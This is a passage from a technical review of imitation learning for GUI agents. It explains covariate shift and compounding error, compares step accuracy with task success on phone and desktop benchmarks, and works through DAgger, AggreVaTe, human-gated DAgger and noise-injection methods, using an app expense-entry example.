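# Compounding error in GUI agents trained from few demonstrations, and whether DAgger-style correction helps on unseen app screens

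## How a GUI agent learns from demonstrations, and what counts as unseen

A GUI agent is a model that operates software through the graphical user interface made for people. It clicks buttons, opens menus, scrolls and types into text fields. A user writes an instruction, such as "set an alarm for six on Saturday", and the agent works through the app until the alarm is set or it reaches its action limit.

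Many GUI agents learn by imitating recordings of people doing tasks. The recordings cover a small part of what an app can display, so the agent eventually meets a screen that nobody demonstrated, either because it made a mistake or because the app is new to it. Imitation learning theory explains how such mistakes compound. It also provides a remedy called DAgger, in which a teacher gives the correct action for states that the learner itself reaches. How much DAgger helps on app screens is an open question. Two alternatives are to record broader demonstrations and to let the agent look up a relevant demonstration while it works.

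### The task as a decision process

The state of a phone or computer includes its running programs, stored data and open page. The agent receives only part of this state, called the observation, and picks an action, which moves the device to a new state. Because part of the state is hidden, this setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it for GUI agents. An instruction $\ell$ specifies the goal. At step $t$, the agent has an observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot, and a history $h_t$ of its earlier observations and actions. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \ell, h_t, o_t)$, which is the model with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next action $a_t$. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent succeeds or has taken the maximum number of actions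 $T$, called the horizon.

Some agents work from an interface tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen with their types and labels, instead of a screenshot. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026) and favoured screenshots. Labels in the tree are optional and developers often leave them out, while visual conventions vary less between apps. The researchers therefore suspect that an agent that relies on labels will break when it moves to another app.

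The list of actions is short. *LearnAct* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses seven for phones: tap a point, type, swipe, press home, press back, press enter, and declare the task complete.

In live benchmarks, the agent's own actions determine every later screen. AndroidWorld, the usual one for phone agents, has 116 tasks in 20 apps. In the protocol that *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) follows, a script first restores the app's data and returns the phone to its home screen. The agent then acts within a step budget that depends on the task's difficulty, and a completion check determines whether it succeeded. The desktop benchmark OSWorld has 369 tasks. In *PACT* (2026), a training method for GUI agents, a task counts as a success only if it gets a full score from the benchmark's own checker. The best PACT model finished 80 of the 116 phone tasks and 163 of the 369 desktop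 ones.

Suppose a user wants to record a lunch as an expense, with its price and the category "travel". This takes 15 actions in app A, and the agent has three demonstrations of it. The user then switches to app B, a different expense tracker, and gives the same instruction. The agent has no demonstrations for app B.

Three demonstrations would be far too few to train a network from scratch. Early GUI agents were trained that way, but their successors build on pretrained models, as Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. For the model in the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Venus Team started with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and produces text), and trained it on 10 billion tokens of GUI data from more than 30 datasets before any reinforcement learning. A model like this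 can already read a button label and roughly predict what a plus icon does. "Few demonstrations" therefore means a few in addition to extensive general training. In LearnAct, it means one to three recorded tasks from the same app, which a pretrained model uses for reference as it works.

### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

Behavioural cloning turns the recordings into a labelled dataset. Each recorded step is one example, with the instruction, history and screen as the input and the demonstrator's next action as the right answer. Sager and colleagues found it to be the most common way of adapting an agent to a particular environment. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) sets out the standard loss for web agents. For one task with demonstrations of $T$ steps, it comes to

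$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\; \underset{h_t \sim d_t^E}{\mathbb{E}}\left[-\log p_\theta(h_t)\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the history (here including the current screen), drawn from the demonstrator's distribution $d_t^E$, with E for expert, and $p_\theta(h_t)$ is the probability that the model then gives to the demonstrator's next action. The bracket is the penalty on a single step. If the model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. Fine-tuning a language model on expert trajectories is an instance of the same method, since the model writes its action as text and training raises the probability of that text.

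The agent is trained on histories from $d_t^E$, the distribution that arises when the demonstrator acts. When the agent acts, the histories come from its own distribution, $d_t^{\pi}$. The difference between the two is covariate shift. Suppose the agent, halfway through the expense form in app A, taps the date field instead of the amount, and a calendar opens. If none of the three demonstrations ever opened the calendar, the loss has not directly shaped what the model does there. A second mistake is now more likely than the first was, and a third more likely still. This is compounding error, and the theory bounds how fast it can grow.

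The shift can also start before the screen looks any different. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *UI-S1* that the history contains the demonstrator's actions during ordinary offline training, but the agent's own actions and written reasoning during use. An agent that reaches the correct screen by a clumsy route therefore still has a history unlike those it was trained on.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

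"Unseen screen" runs together three situations with different causes.

One is the off-path screen: a screen of a demonstrated app that the demonstrations never passed through, such as the stray calendar in app A. To make this idea precise, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, mapped ten phone apps as graphs, with 2,909 screens as nodes and the actions that lead from one screen to another as edges. For each task they marked the part of the graph that leads towards the goal, and they labelled every step of a run as on path, stagnation, deviation or recovery. The marked part includes all the valid routes they found, so it is wider than what a handful of demonstrations would cover. An agent that strays from the demonstrations may have found another way to do the task. *Speculative Rollback Correction* makes the same point about web tasks, where a user can often reach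 the same result by searching, browsing or filtering.

Another unseen case is a new task in a demonstrated app. For example, a user who has only shown the agent how to add an expense in app A asks it to delete last month's taxi fare. Many of the screens will be familiar, but the new instruction changes the right action on them. Liu and colleagues paired each of 251 test tasks with the most similar demonstrated task from the same app. In 49 of the pairs, the screens were very similar but the actions were not.

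An unseen app is one for which the agent's training included no demonstrations or interaction. Unfamiliar screens there don't require a mistake by the agent, because the app itself is different and the same action can have different consequences. In app A the plus button might open a new expense, while in app B a plus button in the same corner might open a new account, with expenses one menu deeper. Covariate shift, in its strict statistical sense, means that the inputs change while the correct answer to each input stays the same. That fits the stray calendar, since someone who knows app A could say what to tap, and the answer would hold the next time. It may not fit app B, where the correct answer to a nearly identical input may differ. The agent will also make its own mistakes in app B, so a failed episode there can result from the change of app, the agent's earlier mistakes, or both.

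Pretraining makes "unseen" a matter of degree, because a model's pretraining data may well include screenshots of app B. Outsiders usually cannot check this.

The benchmarks cover these cases unevenly. AndroidControl (Li and colleagues) contains 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps, with separate test sets for unseen tasks, apps and app categories. (The sets overlap, since an episode from an unseen category also counts as an unseen app and an unseen task.) Every screen in them comes from a person doing the task properly, so none was produced by an agent's own mistake. Agents do reach such screens in AndroidWorld, but a high score there doesn't necessarily show that an agent can handle unseen apps. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated its training data inside AndroidWorld's own emulator, in 20 Android apps, while keeping the benchmark's test instructions out.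 Its best model scores 64.7% on AndroidWorld, which mostly measures performance on new tasks in apps the training had covered.

### Why step accuracy and task success come apart

Researchers mainly score agents on step accuracy, the share of recorded screens on which the agent predicts the demonstrated action, and task success, the share of live episodes that end with the task done. Step accuracy can be high while task success is low, partly because a task requires several correct steps in a row. Li and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect". If one wrong step ruins a task and steps succeed independently, an agent needs 99% accuracy per step to finish a five-step task 95% of the time.

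*UItron* (2025), which presents a GUI model of that name, shows the effect almost in isolation. It reports scores for several models on 109 recorded tasks in Chinese phone apps, with 545 steps in all, or an average of five per task. The model UI-TARS-72B predicted 80.5% of the steps correctly but got every step right in only 32.8% of the tasks. If errors were independent, a model with 80.5% accuracy per step would get five steps in a row right about 34% of the time. The drop from 80.5% to 32.8% cannot be compounding error, because the test used recorded screens throughout, so a mistake never changed which screen the model saw next.

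Scores based on recordings can also be too low, because they penalise any valid action that the demonstrator didn't take. Sager and colleagues cite a web agent whose task success rose from 12% to 36% when people judged it live instead of against recordings. Faulty labels can also lower scores. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) reports that cleaning up the AndroidControl test data raised the score of one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, from around 60% to 76.5%.

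Yang and colleagues put these effects into one inequality. Write $M$ for step accuracy on the recordings and $\bar\eta$ for the average probability that the agent picks a valid action other than the demonstrated one. The true error rate on recorded screens is then $1 - M - \bar\eta$. Write $C$ for the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a screen at some step and how often that screen occurs in the recordings. If every failure involves at least one invalid action, the probability $J$ of finishing a live task satisfies

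$$J \;\geq\; 1 - T \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \bar\eta)$$

A long horizon weakens the guarantee, and so does a large mismatch between the agent's screens and the recorded ones, so two agents with the same $M$ can have quite different chances of success. The proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen absent from the recordings. On such a screen, the denominator of the ratio $C$ is zero, so the inequality provides no guarantee and step accuracy is no longer informative.

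Step accuracy and whole-task success do not always rise together. During offline reinforcement learning on recorded steps, the Venus Team saw step accuracy climb steadily while whole-task success peaked and then fell. Lu and colleagues compared models on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld and found that the step score accounted for only 47% of the variation in live success. When they rescored the models on the same recordings, keeping each agent's own outputs in its history and stopping the run at the first mismatch, the new score accounted for 93%. The agent still never sees an off-path screen under this method, so the improvement must come from the realistic history and from counting unbroken runs.

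Recorded episodes can't test whether an agent recovers from a mistake, because when it taps the wrong button, the dataset has no screen showing the result. The scorer either stops or moves on to the next recorded screen as if the tap had been right. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, and Cheng and colleagues evaluate only on live benchmarks because of it. The training data has the same gap. Li and colleagues told their annotators to avoid unnecessary actions, which makes sense for collecting clean data but leaves a cloned agent with hardly any examples of someone recovering from a mistake.

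Live runs let an agent go back and fix its errors, which tests on recordings do not. The *UItron* team credits this for its 72-billion-parameter model's rise from 47.4% of tasks on recordings to 54.1% on real devices. The comparison is rough, since the live test kept only 86 of the 109 tasks and used a language model as judge. Zhang and colleagues have firmer evidence that agents can stray and still succeed. They examined 3,718 live runs by eleven models and found a deviation or a loop in 51.24% of the successful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the eleven but the lowest score for getting back on path after leaving it. Selection may explain some of that low score, because a model that seldom strays may do so mainly on the hardest screens.

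## The case for correction: errors compound, and DAgger limits them

Researchers who favour correction think cloning fails because of which states the recordings cover, and think more recordings of the same kind don't fix this. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) writes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it". The learner has to drive, and a teacher has to correct what it does. Bagnell, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote the two papers behind the argument.

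### Why more recordings of the same kind don't help

Driving is the original example. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that the car would steer towards the edge of the road and then fail to recover.

Bagnell gives an example from a video game. A person drives a kart around a track, and linear regression learns to predict the steering from the screen. When the resulting controller drives, it soon leaves the road. Bagnell attributes this to covariate shift, because a small steering error moves the kart off the centre line, where training images are rare. He also rules out the usual explanations. A linear model predicts the driver's steering well enough, and its error on held-out images is close to its training error, so it isn't overfitting. Training on a much larger set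 of recordings doesn't help either.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) measured this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The cloned controller kept falling off no matter how many laps it was trained on, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of Mario standing right against one and often got stuck there.

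### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can add up. Suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts for $T$ steps. Let $\pi^*$ be the teacher. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the teacher at step $t$, in a state drawn from the teacher's own runs, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. Then

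$$J(\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

To derive this, start the clone and the teacher in the same state and look for their first disagreement. Until then they take the same actions and see the same states. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the teacher also reaches, and the probability that it falls on step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From that point on, counting step $t$ itself, $T-t+1$ steps remain. In the worst case each of them costs the clone 1 and the teacher nothing. Adding up the possibilities gives

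$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\leq\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. In ordinary supervised learning, mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next one, so the second factor is missing and the expected number of mistakes is $T\epsilon$.

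Take the lunch expense in app A, with $T = 15$ and an error probability of 0.05 at every step, and let each wasted action cost 1. The chance of fifteen correct actions in a row is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. Now suppose that the agent never recovers: once it has opened the stray calendar, it wastes every remaining action. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this case as a cascade of errors, in which the learner can't get back to states that the expert has seen. Step $t$ is then lost if the agent has erred at that step or earlier, which has probability $1 - 0.95^t$. The expected loss is

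$$\sum_{t=1}^{15}\left(1 - 0.95^{t}\right) \;\approx\; 4.8 \text{ steps}$$

The bound is 11.25, more than twice as much, because $\epsilon$ is only an average. An agent that errs with probability 0.75 on its first action and never errs again on the teacher's screens also averages 0.05. If it can't undo that first mistake, it loses all fifteen steps three times out of four, for an average loss of $0.75 \times 15 = 11.25$ steps. Ross and Bagnell's example showing that the bound is tight fits this pattern, since the clone's $J$ in it is $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. For a GUI agent, the equivalent would be opening the wrong account with the first tap.

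The same arithmetic for other task lengths, with the error probability still at 0.05, shows how the horizon matters:

| Actions in the task | Chance of no error | Steps lost if each error wastes one step | Steps lost if the agent never recovers | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 46% | 0.75 | 4.8 | 11.25 |
| 30 | 21% | 1.5 | 15.1 | 45 |

Doubling a task's length from 15 to 30 actions doubles the loss if errors stay separate and roughly triples it if the agent never recovers. At 30 actions, the bound exceeds the 30 steps the agent could lose, so it is no longer informative.

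A pretrained GUI agent can usually recover from some mistakes, as the detours in many of Zhang and colleagues' successful runs show. Bagnell allows for recovery by reading $T$ as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can propagate. If the agent usually closes the calendar at once, the effective horizon is a couple of steps, however long the task is.

The result also depends on how cost is defined. GUI benchmarks score each episode as a success or a failure, so the total cost of an episode is at most 1. The derivation above then bounds the clone's extra chance of failure by $T\epsilon$, which is 75% for the lunch expense, where the actual chance of at least one error is 54%. Quadratic growth requires costs that accumulate from step to step, such as wasted actions. Some later theorists who normalise the total cost argue that interaction need not help.

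### DAgger, line by line

One of Ross and Bagnell's early remedies was to train a separate policy for every step. The first policy is trained by ordinary behavior cloning on the opening screen. The trainer runs it for one step, then the teacher takes over, and the teacher's actions on the resulting screens are used to train the second policy. The process repeats for each later step. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of screen it will see in use, including screens reached through earlier policies' errors, so it can learn to recover from them. But the fifteen-step lunch expense would need fifteen policies, trained in order, and the agent couldn't finish the task until the last one was ready.

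DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy on the same principle:

```
start with an empty dataset D
for each round i = 1 ... N:
    run a mixture of teacher and learner for T steps
    get the teacher's action for every state visited
    add these pairs of state and teacher's action to D
    train a new learner on all of D
keep the learner that does best in validation
```

At each step in round $i$, the mixture takes the teacher's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's with probability $1-\beta_i$. Ross and colleagues normally set $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of plain demonstrations. Three recordings of the lunch expense would provide 45 labelled screens in that round. The simplest schedule then sets $\beta_i$ to zero from the second round on, so the learner acts alone.

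Handing control to the learner more slowly can help if the early learner is so poor that it fills the dataset with useless states. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when $\beta$ was halved each round and 2,980 with the abrupt drop, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. The researchers think the teacher's occasional moves freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the data more varied. Cutting $\beta$ by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

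The teacher then labels every visited state with an action, whether the teacher or the agent acted there. When the agent opens the calendar in app A, the teacher's label is "press back", but with $\beta = 0$ the agent follows its own choice and might select a date. The teacher labels the resulting screen too, so the dataset comes to include screens reached after two or three mistakes in a row.

The new pairs are then added to the old ones, because a learner trained only on the new pairs could forget the ordinary route while learning to handle the calendar. Training starts again on the combined dataset, and the next round shows which mistakes the new learner makes. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to language-model agents, randomly choosing whether the learner or the teacher acts on each turn and recording the teacher's answer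 either way.

In Super Tux Kart, each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. Bagnell says the cloned controller failed three or four times per lap with the same number of labels. The gain was smaller on a handwriting task, in which the learner read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with cloning to 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the input in this task depends on the learner's earlier output. In an app, the agent's last action determines the whole next screen, so app control is closer to the kart task. But these were simple linear models with no pretraining, so we can infer little about a modern GUI agent from the size of the gains.

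### From no regret to a linear bound

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that choose in each round before seeing the loss. In round $i$ the algorithm picks a policy $\hat\pi_i$ and incurs a loss $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$. Its regret is the difference between its average loss and that of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

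Ross and colleagues defined the loss in round $i$ as the rate of disagreement with the teacher on the states that round $i$'s policy visits. Leaving aside the teacher's share of the mixture, this gives

$$\min_{i}\,\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\leq\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

Here $\gamma_N$ is the regret after $N$ rounds, and $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy on all the states collected. The first inequality holds because the best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average, and the second is the definition of regret. The left side measures how often a policy errs on the states it reaches itself, which cloning doesn't control. Retraining on all the data collected so far is an online algorithm called Follow-the-Leader, and it is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single minimum).

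A second argument turns this error rate into a cost. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy that follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and the teacher after that. Moving the handover one step at a time from the start of the task to the end gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Each bracket compares two runs that differ only in who chooses at step $t$, in a state that the learner has reached. If the learner and the teacher agree there, the difference is zero. If they disagree, it is at most $u$, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher acts from then on. The sum is therefore at most $u$ times the expected number of disagreements, which is $uT\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on its own states. For DAgger as a whole, Ross and colleagues obtain

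$$J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

for at least one policy in the sequence, where $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The number of rounds must be of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, with unlimited data in each. With only a few runs per round, the number they can guarantee to be enough rises to order $u^2T^2$.

The two bounds use different error rates. Cloning's $\epsilon$ is the error rate on screens the teacher visited, while DAgger's $\epsilon_N$ also covers unusual screens the learner reached by mistake, where the right action may be harder to predict. DAgger can have the higher error rate and still lose fewer steps.

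### Recoverability: a calendar and a payment

The quantity $u$ is called recoverability. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the teacher finish the task, and $u$ is the largest value of $Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))$ over all states the learner can reach and all actions available there.

Suppose the agent opens the calendar by mistake. The tap wastes one action, and the teacher needs one more to press "back" and resume the task where it left off. If every possible mistake is like this, $u = 2$. With $T = 15$ and an error rate of 0.05 on the agent's own screens, the expected loss is at most $2 \times 15 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ steps, provided the action limit allows for the extra actions. At an error rate of 0.16, this bound would equal the 4.8 steps lost by the clone that never recovers.

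Now suppose that app A can also send money, and the agent's first tap sends a payment to the wrong person. The teacher can no longer complete the task properly, so all fifteen steps are lost and $u = 15$. The bound becomes $15 \times 15 \times 0.05 = 11.25$, the same as the quadratic figure. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, their analysis does not guarantee any improvement over cloning.

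Because $u$ is a maximum, one reachable payment button can determine its value for the whole task. Rare, costly mistakes have less effect on the sum from which the bound is derived, since it weights each mistake by how often it happens. If 99 mistakes in 100 add two steps and the other adds fifteen, the average is 2.13 and the expected loss is about 1.6 steps. However, the theory caps the cost of each step at 1, so losing five euros counts the same as losing five thousand unless the designer scales the costs by the amount at stake.

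### What the guarantee takes for granted

DAgger needs a teacher that can give the right action in any state the learner visits. For Mario, the teacher was a program with full access to the game's internal state, and each round produced 5,000 labelled examples. Few apps have such a program. A person could label the lunch expense task instead, but twenty rounds of a single 15-step run would take 300 labels, compared with 45 for the three original recordings. The person would also have to work out what the agent had already done on each unexpected screen, and whether it could be undone.

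The learner must also train in the environment where it will work, because the error rate in the bound is measured on the states the learner reaches there. If the agent trains and works in app A, those states include the calendars it opens by mistake. The theorem gives no guarantee for app B. Training in the live app is also risky because the learner's mistakes have real effects. An agent that can send money needs a test account or an emulator that behaves like the real app.

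DAgger also takes repeated rounds of running, labelling and retraining. The theorem requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, which for $T = 15$ is 30 if the worst mistake is a stray calendar and 225 if it is a payment. These figures are not forecasts, because the theorem leaves out constants and the kart experiment took only five to fifteen rounds. But refitting a linear model takes very little compute, while each round for a large vision-language model requires a new fine-tuning run.

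The remaining condition is that the learner can represent a policy that fits the aggregated labels. Otherwise $\epsilon_N$ stays large and the bound is weak. In Bagnell's account, either the supervised problem becomes too hard to solve within the target error, or training produces a policy that makes only about $T\epsilon$ errors over the whole task. A teacher with extra information can make the problem too hard. For example, if the teacher types the price of the lunch from memory, and the price appears neither on the screen nor in the agent's history, the agent can't learn to predict what the teacher types. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't match their expert, including cases where expert data is limited.

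The formal results also don't cover neural networks, whose training loss isn't convex in the weights. Bagnell acknowledges that the results apply only to settings such as linear predictors and kernel machines. He argues for using DAgger more widely because experience suggests that many other learning methods are stable and predict well.

### AggreVaTe: labels that include the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a car driving near a cliff to show how this can go wrong. After the car has gone over the edge, the teacher's action is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that only maximises agreement may learn to drive off the cliff.

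Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), relaxes the need to fit the labels closely by training on what each misfit would cost. The learner acts up to a randomly chosen step and then tries some action, after which the teacher takes over and finishes the task. The algorithm records the cost of everything from the trial action onwards. It adds this example to the dataset and trains the next policy to choose actions with a low cost of this kind. In app A, a calendar mistake would count as 2 and an early payment as up to 15, so a model that can't get everything right would give up accuracy on the calendar first. The bound is

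$$J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi^*) + T\left(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}\right) + \text{a term that vanishes with more rounds}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the smallest average extra cost that any available policy achieves on the collected states. There is no separate factor $u$, because the errors already carry their costs.

This information is slow to collect because the teacher has to finish a whole task to produce one training example. To learn the consequences of a payment, someone has to send it or supply an estimate. When the algorithm tries actions at random and fits their costs by regression, the main error term also grows with the square root of the number of actions. On a screen with 30 tappable elements, the multiplier is $2\sqrt{30}$, or about 11.

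AggreVaTe can still fail if the teacher is much better than the learner can ever be. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road without trouble, so that road looks best when judged by the teacher's performance. A learner that can't steer precisely enough takes the short road and falls, although it could have driven the long one safely.

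### Human-gated DAgger: the person decides when to take over

Standard DAgger is awkward for a human teacher. With $\beta = 0$, the person keeps giving actions but sees none of them take effect. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, control keeps switching between the person and the policy, which feels to the person like lag in the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people rely on feedback to steer, so their labels get worse in both cases.

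In human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the dataset, so they no longer have to label every visited state. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on weaving between parked cars, in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, then added about 2,000 labels in each of five more rounds. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either cloning or standard DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the lag had spoiled the labels by then, but they didn't test this directly.

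They also warn that the method doesn't suit settings where a person can't spot danger and react quickly. Most apps are easier than a road in this respect, because the screen waits for the next tap. A payment is an exception, since the person has to step in before the tap. When a person chooses when to step in, the recorded states depend partly on where that person steered. Those states match the learner's own less closely than DAgger's do, so the linear bound no longer follows directly.

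### Noise injection: making the teacher recover

In DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), the method of Laskey and colleagues, a program disturbs some of the teacher's actions during demonstrations. The teacher then has to correct the results, so the recordings contain recoveries even though the learner never acts in the environment during data collection.

The disturbances should resemble the learner's own errors. Laskey and colleagues show that the gap between a policy's expected error on the noisy demonstrations and on its own runs is at most

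$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how poorly the noisy teacher's runs cover the learner's. For a teacher who never errs and a learner who sometimes does, the value without noise is infinite, because the learner produces runs that the teacher never would. Suitable noise makes it finite. DART therefore alternates between collecting demonstrations, training a policy and adjusting the noise to that policy's errors. If the actions are discrete, as most GUI actions are, the estimated noise level equals the learner's rate of disagreement with the teacher.

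On simulated walking robots, DART matched DAgger. On the most complex one, a humanoid, DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. It also reduced the teacher's reward during that robot's data collection by only 5%, whereas DAgger ran policies whose reward was 80% lower than the teacher's. In a physical test, four people taught a robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard, with 40 demonstrations for each method. The robot succeeded in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with cloning. With more noise, DART's success rate was 72%, possibly because the disturbances were too large for the teachers to handle.

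With few demonstrations, random disturbances would produce very few recoveries. At a 5% noise level, three recordings of the lunch expense contain 2.25 disturbances on average and have a one-in-ten chance of containing none. The disturbances also rarely match a GUI agent's typical mistakes. On a screen with 30 elements, a random wrong tap has a 1-in-29 chance of landing on the date field, while an agent that confuses the date with the amount may tap it repeatedly. The program would also need a list of buttons it must never press, or it might send the payment itself.

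*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) moves the noise out of the teacher's controls. It first estimates the learner's typical error from the spread of the learner's predicted actions along recorded runs and from simulated runs that blend those actions with the expert's. It then creates artificial states around the recorded human-gated corrections, scattered by about the size of that error, and computes a smooth movement from each state back to the recorded path. These movements become extra training data without additional work from the teacher.

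The tests used simulated robot arms, with a planning program as the teacher and 500 initial demonstrations. On a flat, three-jointed arm, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Five rounds of human-gated DAgger raised this to 87.3%, and the added noise raised it to 89.3%. The best fixed noise level did equally well, so calibration mainly removes the need to search for that level. On a more realistic arm reaching for an engine lever, cloning succeeded in 58.0% of trials and two rounds of human-gated DAgger in 58.1%. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left the teacher little to correct. With the calibrated noise, success was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of four to five percentage points.

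The method relies on an easy way to connect two nearby states. A robot arm that is slightly off its path can move smoothly back to it, but two app screens can look almost identical and still be many actions apart. Pressing "back" returns the agent to the previous screen only if its last action didn't save, delete or send anything.

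## The case for cloning: coverage matters more than interaction

The quadratic bound shows how much damage a given error rate $\epsilon$ can do. It doesn't determine how large $\epsilon$ will be after training on a given number of demonstrations, or whether a teacher who answers questions would reduce it. Researchers who defend cloning start with these questions. They think an agent fails mainly because of gaps in its training data, and that more varied demonstrations can fill them without anyone having to watch the agent work.

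### How fast cloning improves with more demonstrations

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked how well any algorithm can do with $N$ demonstrations. Their setting has a finite number of states $S$, and nothing learned in one state or at one step carries over to another. The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

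In this setting, the clone copies the expert perfectly wherever the recordings show what to do, so all its errors come from states that they missed. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the expert is in state $s$ at a particular step. A state adds to the clone's error if none of the $N$ demonstrations reached it at that step but the next episode does. The expected error rate at that step is therefore at most

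$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,\bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)^{N} \;\leq\; \frac{S}{eN}$$

where $e$ is about 2.72. Each term in the sum is largest when $p(s)$ is close to $1/N$. Common states soon turn up in the recordings, and very rare ones hardly matter.

Suppose one lunch in ten is in a foreign currency, which brings up an extra currency screen in app A. Three demonstrations have a 73% chance of missing that screen, which adds about 7 percentage points to the expected error rate at that step. With thirty demonstrations, the chance of missing it falls to 4% and the added error to 0.4 points.

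Substituting an error rate of order $S/N$ into the quadratic bound gives an expected performance gap from the expert of order $ST^2/N$. With ten times as many demonstrations, the bound falls to a tenth, but it still grows with the square of the horizon $T$.

Rajaraman and colleagues then studied a learner that acts for $N$ episodes and can ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches, as DAgger does. In the worst case, its expected total reward still falls short of the expert's by order $ST^2/N$. The learner never reaches some states in those episodes, so it doesn't know what the expert would do there or where its own actions would lead. In the worst case, a wrong guess in such a state reduces its reward for the rest of the episode.

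This lower bound applies to every algorithm. Ross and Bagnell's example is weaker because it shows only that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ can have a loss that grows quadratically. In their example, cloning matches the expert exactly after a single demonstration.

In the worst case, knowing the environment helps more than having a teacher. If the learner knows exactly how likely each action is to lead to each state, it can work out which policies would reproduce the expert's behaviour, and the gap between its performance and the expert's falls to order $ST^{3/2}/N$. With an emulator, the learner would know these probabilities only approximately, because it would have to estimate them by trying actions.

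### What interaction gains when mistakes are recoverable

The worst case in the 2020 paper contains a bad state that gives no reward and that even the expert can't leave. The equivalent in app A would be if every slip sent a payment to the wrong person. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, adds one action that leads out of the bad state. A mistake then reduces the total reward by at most $u$, the recoverability from DAgger's bound.

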